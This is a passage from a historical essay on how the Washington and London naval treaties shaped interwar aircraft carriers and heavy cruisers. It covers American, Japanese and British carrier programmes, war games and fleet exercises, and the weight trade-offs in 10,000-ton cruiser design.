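*Ranger* was the first American carrier designed as such from the keel up. The Board had fixed her main features before *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service, so her designers had almost no experience with large carriers. President Hoover stopped work on her until the London treaty was ratified, and when the navy opened the shipbuilders' bids in September 1930, the lowest was about $2.16 million more than Congress had allowed. To save money, the bureaus responsible for her design dropped the catapults and a third aircraft lift, cut the space for ammunition, and replaced her torpedo planes with bombers to avoid buying torpedoes. They also left the workshops at the stern, although crews on the larger carriers had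 found that vibration there made it impossible to cut a screw thread above 22 knots.

She entered service in June 1934 with room for about 75 aircraft. That was 5.2 per thousand tons, more than twice the 2.4 that *Lexington* was designed for, even at *Lexington*'s official weight. But the new carrier was 700 tons too heavy, at 14,500, and five ships of that weight would have exceeded the limit with a total of 72,500 tons.

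*Ranger*'s main faults were low speed and weak protection. She could make about 29 knots. By 1931 the navy's war planners wanted 32.5, because carriers were to scout ahead of the battle fleet with heavy cruisers, and a carrier that fell behind would lose her escort. A May 1931 memorandum in the Bureau of Aeronautics' files listed features that *Ranger* lacked and the next ships should have: higher speed, underwater compartments to contain torpedo damage, an armoured deck over the engines, magazines and aircraft fuel, and four fast lifts.

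All of this added weight, and the officers who met that year to divide the remaining tonnage could not agree on what to leave out. Moffett wanted aircraft above all, and said he would go without torpedo protection if it "vitally" reduced their number. Rear Admiral Kalbfus, the director of war plans, was willing to rely on speed and escorts. Once the designers started on protection, he said, "there is no limit to the extent we can go". Captain Smyth of the Bureau of Ordnance warned against repeating the British mistake of building lightly armoured battlecruisers on the theory that speed was defence enough.

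Admiral William Pratt, the Chief of Naval Operations, intended to form three divisions of heavy cruisers and wanted a new carrier for each, so he proposed two ships of 20,000 tons and one the size of *Ranger*. Moffett and the other aviators preferred to continue with 13,800-ton ships, but they accepted Pratt's plan, perhaps because they expected to get nothing otherwise.

Four more ships like *Ranger* would have carried about 300 aircraft. Pratt's three would carry about 230 if the two larger ships matched *Lexington*'s 78, as the Board expected. The navy was therefore giving up roughly 70 aircraft for speed and protection. The trade looks sensible, because a carrier that sinks easily or cannot stay with her escorts may be lost with all her aircraft.

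| Carrier | Commissioned | Tons charged to the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | 1927 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 80,500 |
| *Yorktown* | 1937 | 19,800 | 100,300 |
| *Enterprise* | 1938 | 19,800 | 120,100 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 134,800 |

*Yorktown* reached 33.6 knots on trial, and the navy repeated her design in a third ship, *Hornet*, after the limits lapsed. The navy designed *Wasp* to fit the tonnage that *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* left over. She reached only 29.5 knots and had little protection against torpedoes. In September 1942 three torpedoes from a Japanese submarine sank her. Three hits might have sunk a bigger ship too, but the tonnage limit had left *Wasp* with the weakness that the Board had tried to design out in 1931.

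### Japan's 81,000 tons and the small-carrier exemption

Japan declared *Akagi* and *Kaga* at 26,900 tons each, just under the ordinary limit for a single carrier. That left 27,200 tons of its carrier allowance, enough for one more large carrier or two of *Ranger*'s size. Its first carrier, *Hōshō*, used none of this allowance because ships of 10,000 tons or less did not yet count toward it.

The Americans considered using this gap to add to their fleet. In 1925 their designers sketched a 10,000-ton, 30-knot carrier. The General Board looked at converting cruisers of that size but rejected the idea.

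Japan went further and in 1929 laid down *Ryūjō*, a carrier of about 8,000 tons that lawfully evaded the treaty limits. The evasion came too late, because the London conference opened within weeks. Article 3 of the resulting treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the definition of a carrier to any ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

An 8,000-ton design with one hangar made sense for *Ryūjō* while she was exempt from the tonnage limit. Once she counted against the 81,000 tons, the Japanese navy wanted more aircraft from her. Her designers added a second hangar on top of the first, which doubled her capacity to 48 aircraft but made her dangerously top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild her in the mid-1930s to make her stable. In this case the change in the rules damaged the design more than the original limit had.

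The gap stayed open for about eight years, but *Ryūjō* was the only carrier that any of the five powers began in order to use it. The main reason is probably that 10,000 tons was too little for a good fleet carrier, which is what most admirals wanted.

For its next two carriers Japan fitted the design to the last ton. It declared *Ryūjō* at 7,100 tons and planned on retiring *Hōshō*:

81,000 − 53,800 − 7,100 = 20,100 tons

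Half of that is 10,050 tons, which became the official size of *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*. Both ships came out far heavier.

### The flight-deck cruiser

The London treaty closed one gap and opened another. Under Article 3, a cruiser with a landing deck did not count as a carrier, so long as her designers had not intended her exclusively for that purpose. Article 16 allowed each of the three main navies to fit such decks on a quarter of its total cruiser tonnage. For the United States the sum was:

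(180,000 + 143,500) × 0.25 = 80,875 tons

This was enough for eight ships of 10,000 tons, and it exceeded the 69,000 tons that the Americans had left for carriers after *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. According to a 1941 U.S. Naval Institute article, American naval representatives introduced the clause because they were short of carrier tonnage. Seven ships was a more realistic number than eight, because the United States had few heavy cruisers left to start and just over 73,000 tons of unused light-cruiser tonnage.

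A 1931 plan described a 10,000-ton ship with a speed of 32 knots and a range of 10,000 nautical miles. She would carry nine 6-inch guns and have an angled flight deck 350 feet long and a hangar for 24 aircraft. Seven of these ships would have carried 168 aircraft, more than *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were designed to carry together, without using any of the carrier tonnage allowance.

Moffett wanted to build all eight. Pratt and Rear Admiral Mark Bristol, the chairman of the General Board, wanted to build one and test it thoroughly. Bristol complained in a letter that "the tail is wagging the dog and aircraft is the tail". The navy built none. Hoover halted naval construction in 1932, and the Board shelved the plans. When Franklin Roosevelt resumed construction the next year, the navy had money for proper carriers and needed ordinary cruisers more urgently than an experiment. Moffett, the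 ship's strongest supporter, had died that April in the crash of the airship *Akron*.

Designers made a last attempt at a flight-deck cruiser in December 1939. Shipscribe's *Proposed Flight Deck Cruiser* describes a ship of 12,000 tons with three 8-inch guns and 24 to 36 aircraft. By then the tonnage limits had lapsed, so the best reason for building her was gone. The hybrid carried 2.4 aircraft per thousand tons, less than half of *Ranger*'s figure. A navy would choose her over a carrier mainly if it had cruiser tonnage to spare but no carrier tonnage, as the United States had expected to have when it proposed the clause.

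### Did the allowance encourage carriers or hold them back?

Somogyi and Blanton argue that the treaty did a good deal to encourage carriers, because it left navies with little unused battleship tonnage but most of their carrier tonnage. Admirals could therefore ask for carriers to use up the allowance. The General Board did so, and it plainly treated the allowance as a target, since it set the size of *Ranger* by dividing the remaining tonnage by five.

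Governments showed little interest in building new carriers under the treaty. Italy was allowed 60,000 tons and built none. France built only *Béarn*. Britain had some 115,000 tons of carriers by 1930, but all of them had been laid down during the First World War or before it, and it laid down no new carrier between the treaty and 1935. Congress authorised only one new carrier in the eleven years after the signing. When the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, the American carriers in service, excluding *Langley*, filled 60 per cent of the allowance.

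For most of the period, lack of money rather than the treaty held American carriers back. Andrade found in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* that naval strategists adjusted to the treaties "far more easily than they were able to abide Congressional neglect". Nofi's *Book Review* of *Warships After Washington*, a history of the five fleets in the 1920s, contrasts the United States, which let its fleet fall below the permitted levels to save money, with Japan, which built up to them.

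Congress eventually adopted the treaty limits as a building target. The government paid for *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* in 1933 from public works funds meant to create jobs. In March 1934, however, the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised the navy to build up to the full treaty limits, which led to *Wasp*. Legislators who would not decide for themselves how many carriers the country needed could agree on the figure that the treaty delegates had chosen twelve years earlier.

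From then on, the same tonnage limit held the Americans back. After allowing for *Wasp*, they had 200 tons left, so they could not plan another carrier until the limits were gone. In May 1938 Congress raised the permitted carrier tonnage by 40,000 tons, which led to *Hornet* and the much larger *Essex*. Pearlman (2010), reviewing John Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation* under the same title, agrees with Kuehn that the treaty froze battleship building yet left the US Navy stronger by 1941. Among the carriers, the first pair is the best evidence for this view, because Congress might well not have bought them in any other form, while *Wasp* is evidence against it.

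The limit constrained Japan sooner and more sharply because Japan used its allowance. It overloaded *Ryūjō* to get more from her tonnage, and it designed *Sōryū* and *Hiryū* to a size that both ships exceeded. Once free of the treaty, it laid down *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku* in 1937 and 1938 at about 25,000 tons each. Somogyi and Blanton judge that these ships successfully balanced aircraft capacity, speed and defensive guns. The 27,200 tons that Japan had left after *Akagi* and *Kaga* would have been enough for only one ship of that size.

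## Why the same carrier rules produced different air arms

The 1922 treaty allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each, with the same limits on every ship. In 1930 Britain had twice as many carriers as the United States but probably flew fewer aircraft from them. By the end of 1941 American carriers carried more than twice as many aircraft as British ones. To fight with carriers, a navy needs more than the ships. It also needs good aircraft, trained pilots, a quick routine for launching and landing, and admirals who know what a strike can do, none of which the treaty regulated.

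| Navy | Allowance (tons) | Carriers, 1930 | Aircraft, 1930 | Carriers, December 1941 | Aircraft, December 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | 3 | about 180 | 7 | about 500 |
| Britain | 135,000 | 6 | about 150 | 8 | about 220 |
| Japan | 81,000 | 3 | about 140 | 10 | about 500 |
| France | 60,000 | 1 | about 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out escort carriers, small ships converted from merchant vessels. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017) gives the American and Japanese carrier totals for 1941; four of Japan's ten were small. The aircraft figures are estimates that add up the ships' usual air groups and could be off by a few dozen. France's *Béarn* spent 1941 idle at Martinique without an air group.

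All five navies were bound by the same treaty, so its text alone cannot explain why their air arms differed so much. The treaty could still have raised or lowered the number of carriers everywhere, but comparing the five would not show this because no major navy stayed outside the treaty. The navies also differed in budget, likely enemies and organisation, and five cases are too few to separate these causes by comparing totals. Even the common rules had unequal effects, since the United States and Japan had huge unfinished hulls to convert and Britain had none. The decisions made inside each navy are better evidence of why the air arms differed.

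### Carrier battles on paper

Until late 1927 the US Navy's only carrier was the slow, experimental *Langley*, so officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, simulated carrier battles in war games. Friedman, who went through the surviving records, describes the games as the navy's laboratory. The rules set how fast aircraft flew, how often bombs hit and how long a carrier took to land its planes. Under the 1923 rules, one aircraft could land every two minutes, and two 100-pound bombs wrecked a flight deck.

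In early 1924 the students fought over a convoy carrying oil and other supplies from Guam to the Philippines. Blue, the American side, and Orange, the Japanese side, had one carrier each. When Orange sent twelve bombers against the Blue carrier, fighters shot down eight and the others missed. The next day Blue aircraft dropped 66 bombs on the Orange carrier and hit it eight times, demolishing its flight deck. Orange aircraft already in the air had nowhere to land and came down in the sea. Blue also lost 17 fighters, which ran out of fuel and ditched because their carrier landed aircraft too slowly.

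Such games taught officers to think of a carrier's striking power as a "pulse", a word that Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011), in *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, use for it. A battleship can keep firing, while a carrier delivers one heavy blow and then has to recover, refuel and rearm her aircraft. That makes the size of the first blow very important. Blue's eight hits from 66 bombs give a hit rate, p, of about 12 per cent. If each of n bombs has that chance independently, and two hits wreck the deck, the chance of wrecking it is

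1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This comes to 35 per cent for ten bombs and 96 per cent for forty. Four separate attacks with ten bombs each would score as many hits in total, but the enemy carrier could launch her own strike between attacks, and her fighters could intercept each small group in turn.

In a 1925 war game, two large American carriers met six smaller British ones with about the same total number of aircraft. Both American carriers and four of the British ones lost their flight decks, leaving Britain with two working carriers. The college used this result to argue that the navy needed many carriers as well as many aircraft.

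The games' results partly reflected their rules. If the rules let two light bombs wreck a flight deck, striking first will look decisive whether or not it would be in a real battle. Rear Admiral Ernest King, who succeeded Moffett as head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, pointed out in 1935 that war had not yet really tested naval aircraft, so the rules rested partly on opinion. One early rule, that only a shipyard could repair a wrecked flight deck, turned out to be too pessimistic for American ships. Friedman thinks the games helped make repairs at sea possible, because officers who had seen so many decks wrecked in play wanted light wooden decks that a crew could patch themselves.

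### From eight aircraft to twenty-eight

Captain Joseph Reeves almost certainly commanded the Blue aircraft in the 1924 game, and he went on to head the college's tactics department. In the autumn of 1925, after qualifying as an aviation observer, he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft, mainly the eight on *Langley*. He told its pilots that he wanted fourteen on board, and later more.

The main obstacle was landing. *Langley*'s crew took each aircraft below before the next one could land, because anything left on the flight deck was in the way. In December 1925 they needed 35 minutes to land and stow ten aircraft, which was considered excellent.

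By June 1926 Reeves had a wire barrier across the deck. The crew pushed each aircraft forward as soon as it had landed, raised the barrier behind it and brought in the next. According to Naval Gazing (2025), a pilot who missed the arresting wires ran into the barrier instead of the parked aircraft, usually wrecking the propeller. After the last landing, the crew moved the aircraft back to the stern for the next launch. By August an aircraft could land every 90 seconds.

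Faster landing allowed a carrier to use more aircraft in one strike. Suppose that each has fuel for two hours, and that flying to the target and back takes one. All of them then have to land within the remaining 60 minutes:

- at 3.5 minutes each: 60 / 3.5 ≈ 17 aircraft
- at 1.5 minutes each: 60 / 1.5 = 40 aircraft

Reeves now expected *Langley* to operate 28 aircraft, and a photograph from March 1930 shows 24 on her deck. Because aircraft could stay on the flight deck, hangar size no longer determined how many a carrier could take. The new method worked, and the navy developed it on a coal ship whose conversion to a carrier had nothing to do with the treaty.

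Friedman credits the games with giving Reeves the idea. That is plausible, but he infers it from what Reeves did next, because Reeves's reactions to the games are not on record. *Langley*'s tiny hangar and slow lifts gave Reeves another good reason to park aircraft on deck.

### Careers for aviators

Reeves had support in Washington from Moffett's Bureau of Aeronautics, which the navy had set up in 1921. The bureau bought aircraft, trained pilots and had some influence over their promotion. It also controlled its own money, so it could keep improving equipment such as arresting gear and engine starters without having to fight for them in each year's budget (van Tol 1997, *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*).

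In the mid-1920s Congress passed a law that reserved command of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations for aviators, so a young officer could learn to fly without giving up hope of commanding a ship.

The bureau also encouraged companies to develop more powerful engines, then held competitions for aircraft built around them. A torpedo bomber designed in 1934 could fly 700 miles with a 1,000-pound torpedo, while one designed in 1939 could fly 1,200 miles with 1,600 pounds of weapons.

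### *Saratoga* attacks the Panama Canal

From 1923 the US Navy tested its ideas in fleet problems, large exercises in which opposing forces fought a simulated campaign at sea. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* first took part in January 1929. Admiral Pratt's Black force had to disable the Panama Canal, and Vice Admiral Montgomery Taylor's Blue force had to defend it. Time's *Canal Destroyed* reported 99 Black ships and 75 Blue ones. Each side had one of the big carriers. *Langley* missed the exercise because of engineering trouble. Umpires decided which ships and targets counted as hit.

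Pratt first planned to approach by a roundabout route near the Galápagos Islands, with battleships and destroyers escorting *Saratoga*, but the navy could not afford enough fuel to send all the destroyers that way. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes how Reeves, by then a rear admiral, suggested sending *Saratoga* ahead at high speed with a single cruiser. This was one of the first independent carrier operations, and it was partly a way to save oil.

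The day before the strike, Black battleships emerged from a squall and opened fire on *Lexington* while she was launching aircraft. The umpires should have declared her sunk, but they wanted to keep her in the exercise, so they ruled her heavily damaged and cut her speed to 18 knots. That left her too slow to find *Saratoga*.

At 5:48 on the morning of 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal, *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft. They reached the Miraflores and Gatun locks at about seven and caught the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled both sets of locks destroyed and the canal unusable. The defenders shot down none of the attackers, though several ran low on fuel and had to land and surrender. Blue battleships then found *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" her, and a submarine soon "sank" her again, but the umpires let her continue.

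Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole US Fleet, spent half of his report on aviation and worried about how much danger the carriers had been in. Pratt thought destroying the canal would have been worth losing the ship. Commander Eugene Wilson, a member of Reeves's staff, later called the raid the first step towards the carrier task forces of the Second World War, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts.

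The exercise was good evidence that a fast carrier could deliver 70 aircraft at once, far more than *Langley* could carry. It was much weaker evidence that carriers could replace battleships, because the targets were canal locks, which could not move and whose exact location both sides knew. Van Tol points out that the bombs of the 1920s could not sink large ships, and that a torpedo attack on a ship with anti-aircraft guns was close to suicidal.

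Many officers remained unconvinced for less respectable reasons. In a 1932 exercise, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell's carriers surprised Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning. The defenders later persuaded the umpires that anti-aircraft fire had hit 45 of his aircraft. According to American Heritage's *Early Warning*, the umpires' final report did not mention the raid.

### Britain's early lead

Britain invented the carrier and ended the First World War well ahead of other countries in carrier aviation. But in April 1918 the government had merged its naval and army air services into the Royal Air Force. From then on, the navy owned the carriers and the Air Force controlled their aircraft. The government did not decide to give the navy control of them until 1937, and the handover was completed in 1939.

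Many of the officers who had experimented with attacks from carriers moved to the new Royal Air Force, where officers got promoted by believing in strategic bombing. The Royal Navy thus lost the people who might have led its aviation as Moffett and Reeves did in the United States. Van Tol adds that American aviators who disliked a decision could appeal to Congress or the newspapers, while British admirals had to persuade an Air Ministry that was often hostile.

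British air groups were small for several reasons that reinforced one another. The Air Force opposed larger carrier capacity because every naval aircraft came out of a budget it wanted to spend on bombers. British carriers normally carried only as many aircraft as their hangars could hold. The navy bought so few aircraft that manufacturers had little reason to design fast ones for it. Because each ship had only a few slow aircraft, admirals thought of carriers as support for the battleships, mainly for scouting and correcting gunfire, and that role did not require a large air group. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman notes that students at the Royal Naval College in the 1930s heard only one lecture on naval aviation.

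In 1930, Britain's roughly 115,000 tons of carriers held about 1.3 aircraft per thousand tons, compared with 2.4 for *Lexington*. This was partly because Britain had started early. Van Tol argues that it was stuck with ships designed before anyone knew what sustained flying required, and that the navy learned the wrong lessons from them. Britain could have replaced them at any time under the treaty, but it lacked the money.

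By the late 1930s small air groups were also a deliberate choice. The *Illustrious* class, begun in 1937, had armoured hangars to protect aircraft from bombs. The 1936 treaty limited carriers to 23,000 tons, so the armour used up weight that could have gone into a larger hangar. *Ark Royal*, the last British carrier before the armoured ships, had a much larger air group (Naval Gazing, 2024). The armour proved useful in 1945, when the decks withstood Japanese suicide attacks like those that caused terrible fires on American carriers.

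### Japan brings its carriers together

Japan had no independent air force, so its navy controlled its own aircraft and pilots, as the American navy did. After the war Japanese officers wrote that they had followed the US Navy step by step. But Japanese naval pilots also had recent combat experience, which the Americans lacked, from fighting over Shanghai in 1932 and across China from 1937. Jones (2026) judges in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that Japan entered the Pacific war with better carrier aircraft, more experienced pilots and more refined doctrine than the United States.

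Japanese carrier doctrine called for striking the enemy's carriers first. For most of the 1930s, however, the navy planned to keep its own carriers apart, so that an enemy who found one would not find them all. It dropped this plan after combat in China showed the value of large aircraft formations. In April 1941 it put most of its carriers under one command, the First Air Fleet. That December, six of them attacked Pearl Harbor, more than any other navy had ever used in one strike.

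Concentrating carriers made it easier for an enemy to hit several at once, as officers had feared. At Midway in June 1942, American dive-bombers hit three of Japan's four carriers within minutes. The three American carriers had about as many aircraft as the four Japanese ones, which Friedman attributes to Reeves's practice of parking aircraft on deck. Japan had also trained too few pilots to replace its losses. The US Navy had prepared to train pilots in large numbers because players in war games at Newport lost aircraft so quickly.

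*Passing the Baton* argues that the treaties pushed Japan towards carriers and air power by limiting its conventional warships. Cho (2017), in *International Relations, New Technology, and Adaptation of the Military Innovation*, also partly credits the treaties, along with new technology and the war in China. The argument is more convincing for Japanese aviation as a whole, which included long-range land-based bombers, than for carriers, which the treaties also capped. Japan also did not mass its carriers until more than four years after the limits had lapsed.

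### Allowances nobody used

France used little more than a third of its allowance on *Béarn*. It began another carrier only in 1938 and never finished it. Italy had no carrier when it entered the war in 1940 and did not seriously start converting a liner until 1941.

Permission to build carriers had almost no effect on France and Italy, whose governments did not much want them. Geography partly explains this. Aircraft from Italy, Sicily and Libya could cover much of the central Mediterranean, so an Italian carrier would have duplicated what airfields already provided. Historians have studied the French and Italian navies much less than the other three, so explanations based on their organisation are thin. A reader's comment on Naval Gazing suggests that France had organisational troubles like Britain's, while the Italian navy itself opposed carriers.

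### Four explanations

In *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, Hone and Mandeles (1987) compared how Britain, Japan and the United States absorbed new technology under shrinking budgets and tightening treaty limits. In later work with Friedman, they attributed American success to the way four institutions worked together. The War College suggested what carriers might do, and the fleet tried it. The Bureau of Aeronautics developed the aircraft, and the General Board weighed the evidence before recommending what to build. These institutions could correct one another's mistakes, and the Royal Navy had no comparable arrangement.

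Van Tol reaches much the same conclusion, but he worked directly from a 1994 study by Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, so his agreement is not independent support. He puts more weight on Air Force control and on the old ships that Britain could not afford to replace.

The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that armed forces innovate in peacetime when respected senior officers create a path by which younger ones can practise a new way of fighting and still reach high rank. Moffett fits this very well, and the lack of such a path helps to explain the British case. Japan is harder to explain this way because, according to Friedman, it did much less than the United States to reserve commands for aviators. Vice Admiral Nagumo Chūichi, who led the carriers to Pearl Harbor, was a torpedo specialist.

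Jones doubts that the prewar US Navy had learned as much as these accounts imply. He agrees that the navy had carriers, pilots and promising exercises, but says it had not reorganised itself around them. In the battles off Guadalcanal in 1942, American carriers fought alone or in loose pairs, with poor radio communications and unreliable control of their fighters. After one of these battles, the captain of *Enterprise* wrote that the navy urgently needed "a sound doctrine". The Pacific Fleet issued one in mid-1943, and by early 1944 it could combine several carriers into a single force that could keep attacking for days.

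This conflicts with Friedman's claim that the new techniques were already in place when the United States entered the war. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they concern different skills. Before the war, the US Navy had learned to operate a single carrier extremely well, with a large air group and fast deck operations. It learned to fight with many carriers together only after it had acquired them and had lost several of its prewar carriers.

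### How much is left for the treaty

Most of the American advantages in these explanations predate the treaty. Between 1915 and 1917, the naval officer Henry Mustin was already describing carriers as a way to attack ships and land targets. Admiral William Sims had the War College writing rules for aircraft from 1919, and the Bureau of Aeronautics dates from 1921. Britain decided to hand its naval aircraft to the Royal Air Force almost four years before the treaty was signed.

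The treaty gave navies a reason to put as many aircraft as possible on each carrier, since it limited ships but not aircraft. In 1931 the U.S. Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics argued that, under the treaty limits, only more aircraft could add much to the fleet's fighting value. Britain had the same limits and the same incentive but responded less strongly, because its navy did not control the aircraft and had not learned to park them on deck.

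Some critics blame the treaty for the US Navy's lack of practice in operating several carriers together. Van Tol writes that treaty limits left too few ships to experiment with, but he finds no compelling evidence that the United States would have built more carriers without the treaties, given how unpopular military spending was. He also knows of no games about multi-carrier operations at the Naval War College in Newport in the 1930s, although games needed no real ships. Friedman, who studied the game records much more fully, says that players regularly used large numbers of carriers from the early 1920s onward. If Friedman is right, a shortage of ships kept the fleet from practising what the college was already simulating, and for most of the period Congress was as responsible for that shortage as the treaty.

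The treaty's clearest contribution was *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Van Tol thinks that without the treaty the navy would have finished both as battlecruisers. He suspects that American designers might then have followed the plans Britain had sent them in 1917 for *Hermes*, a purpose-built carrier that carried about 20 aircraft. Reeves could have parked more on her deck, but hardly the 70 he sent against the Panama Canal.

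## Cruisers: how an upper limit became the standard design

Unlike carriers, cruisers had no limit on total tonnage before 1930, only a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for each ship. Between 1922 and 1930 the five powers began 50 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and 44 of them were designed at or close to the 10,000-ton maximum. That was about twice the size of most light cruisers that fought in the First World War.

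### Where the figures came from

The limits were based on an unusual British class of cruiser, the *Hawkins*. Fandom's *Heavy cruiser* traces the design to 1912, when British designers proposed a long-range cruiser of about 8,000 tons because of a rumour that Germany was building raiders with 6.7-inch guns. The rumour was false and Britain dropped the idea. In 1915 the navy again wanted large cruisers to protect trade on distant oceans, and it built the *Hawkins* class. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) lists these ships at 9,750 tons with seven 7.5-inch guns.

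Most other new cruisers were much smaller. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), a critique of the type, navies had learned from the war to want two kinds of fast ship, very large battlecruisers and light cruisers with 6-inch guns. Ships in between had done badly because they were too slow to catch the light cruisers and too weak to face the battlecruisers.

At Washington the delegates spent more effort on the number of cruisers each navy could have than on their size. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) records that the US Navy's General Board hoped for twice Japan's cruiser strength. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, opposed any ratio because Britain based its cruiser numbers on its empire and trade. According to the Federation of American Scientists, France wanted 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain responded on 24 December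 1921 by refusing all limits on the smaller classes of warship.

With the totals gone, the delegates still needed a line between cruisers and capital ships. A line much below 10,000 tons would have classed Britain's newest cruisers as capital ships, so they drew it just above the *Hawkins* class. They chose the figures to mark this boundary, not to specify a good cruiser. Omitting a total also looked fairly harmless. Hall points out that most of the navies had more small ships left over from the war than they could easily man, and were not yet competing in them.

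### Why a navy builds to the maximum

For patrolling trade routes, a 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns can deal with any armed merchant ship, and a navy can afford more of them than of larger cruisers. But the ship will serve for about twenty years. If a rival builds 10,000-ton cruisers that are just as fast and carry 8-inch guns, the smaller ship may meet one that it can neither outrun nor outfight at long range, since an 8-inch shell weighs more than twice as much as a 6-inch one. The rival's admirals can reason the same way, so each side has cause to build the larger type even if both would prefer the smaller.

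Navies had felt this pressure long before 1922, but an admiral who asked for a 10,000-ton cruiser then could not rule out that a 12,000-ton one would outclass her a few years later. The treaty largely removed that risk. Almost anything above the cruiser limit fell under the building holiday, so a cruiser at the limit was about the strongest new fighting ship a navy could order. The 1931 article counted only seven battlecruisers in the world that could hunt such a ship, and possibly Germany's new *Deutschland*. It concluded that navies wanted these cruisers because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them.

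### Fifty ships

The table counts cruisers with 8-inch guns by the year in which work began on the hull.

| Navy | Laid down, 1922–1930 | Of about 10,000 tons | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Japan | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| United States | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| France | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Italy | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | **44** | **6** |

Britain built the most, although it had the best reasons to prefer small ships. It ended the series with two smaller cruisers, *York* and *Exeter*, to save money. Japan instead began with four ships of about 7,100 tons, designed before the treaty, and then moved to the maximum. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* explains that France and Japan took particular advantage of the unlimited classes to make up for having fewer capital ships.

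The United States started late. A survey of shipbuilding laws by the U.S. Naval Institute shows that Congress authorised 23 cruisers while only the Washington treaty was in force, but funded just 13. Although Congress was reluctant to pay for ships, it did not ask for smaller ones.

These numbers support Roskill's judgement that the treaty made cruisers larger and more heavily armed. They give less support to the idea that the treaty made navies build more cruisers, since Britain wanted 70 anyway and the United States had completed none during the war. Asada's view that Japan led in cruiser design is also fair on speed and armament, though Japan's ships owed some of their advantage to weighing more than Japan declared.

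### Spending 10,000 tons

When a ship's total weight is fixed, adding weight to one part means taking it from another. The figures below are rounded and illustrative, but their proportions are typical of a British treaty cruiser of the mid-1920s, with eight 8-inch guns in four turrets and a speed of 31.5 knots.

| Item | Tons |
|---|---|
| Hull and fittings | 5,500 |
| Engines and boilers | 1,850 |
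| Guns, turrets and ammunition | 1,000 |
| Armour | 1,000 |
| Crew, stores, boats and other equipment | 650 |
| **Total** | **10,000** |

The hull takes more than half of the ship's weight, and a designer cannot cut it much without making the ship weak or unseaworthy. The designer's main choice is how to divide the 3,850 tons among engines, guns and armour.

Speed is expensive. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of her speed, so going from 31.5 to 34 knots takes

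(34 / 31.5)³ ≈ 1.26

times as much power. If the machinery grows in proportion, it gains about 480 tons. To pay for 2.5 knots, the designer has to give up nearly half the armour or almost two of the four turrets.

Armour is just as demanding. Steel plate one inch thick weighs about 40 pounds per square foot. Suppose the engines and magazines occupy 400 feet of the ship's length, and a belt 15 feet high has to cover them on both sides. That is 12,000 square feet, so each inch of thickness costs about 214 tons. A deck 60 feet wide over the same length costs about 429 tons an inch. A 5-inch belt, which could stop an 8-inch shell at medium range, would need

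5 × 214 = 1,070 tons,

more than the whole armour budget, before the designer had covered the deck or a single turret. With a 2-inch belt and a 1-inch deck the total is about 860 tons, which is affordable but keeps out only splinters and light shells.

Most early treaty cruisers had this sort of protection. Their guns could sink any cruiser afloat, but their armour could not resist the same guns. According to the 1931 article, such ships "cannot long survive contact with each other" and were also too slow for their best job, chasing 33-knot light cruisers off the trade routes.

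Designers responded by finding weight elsewhere. In Japan, Hiraga Yuzuru made the side armour part of the hull's structure, so the same steel both protected the ship and held it together. Other designers attached the armour to a finished hull. American designers could find weight more easily because they had been too cautious, and their first treaty cruisers came out well under the limit.

| | *Pensacola* | *New Orleans* |
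|---|---|---|
| Laid down | 1926 | 1931 |
| Standard displacement | about 9,100 tons | about 10,000 tons |
| 8-inch guns | 10 | 9 |
| Speed | 32.5 knots | 32.7 knots |
| Side armour over the engines | 2.5 inches | 5 inches |
| Deck over the engines | 1 inch | 2.25 inches |
| Torpedo tubes | 6 | none |

*New Orleans* had about double the protection at the same speed. At the plate weights above, the thicker side and deck would add about 1,070 tons if they covered the same area. The 900 tons that *Pensacola* left unused would supply most of that. The navy also gave up one gun and all the torpedo tubes, and a more compact engine arrangement shortened the length that needed armour. After five years of practice, designers were getting a much better ship out of the same limit.

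### Seventy cruisers or twenty-five

By the end of 1926 the Admiralty wanted to undo the effect of the limit it had helped to set. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the Third Sea Lord, proposed that future cruisers should be smaller. At the Geneva conference the following summer, the British planned to propose limiting most new cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, with a ratio for the 10,000-ton type. They warned that if cruisers remained a single class with one tonnage total, the higher limit would become the standard for every ship.

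The Admiralty's demand for 70 cruisers does not sound extravagant once Hall sets out the arithmetic. The Admiralty wanted 25 to work with the fleet, five for every three battleships, and another 45 to protect trade. About 12 of those 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving 33 to watch 80,000 miles of shipping routes, or one for about every 2,400 miles.

The Americans had few bases, so they wanted fewer, larger ships. The 1931 article estimated that where Britain could use a 6,500-ton cruiser, the United States needed one of at least 9,000 tons, and that a ship of that size might as well have 8-inch guns. Admiral Jones wanted 25 ships of the largest type within the American maximum of 400,000 tons.

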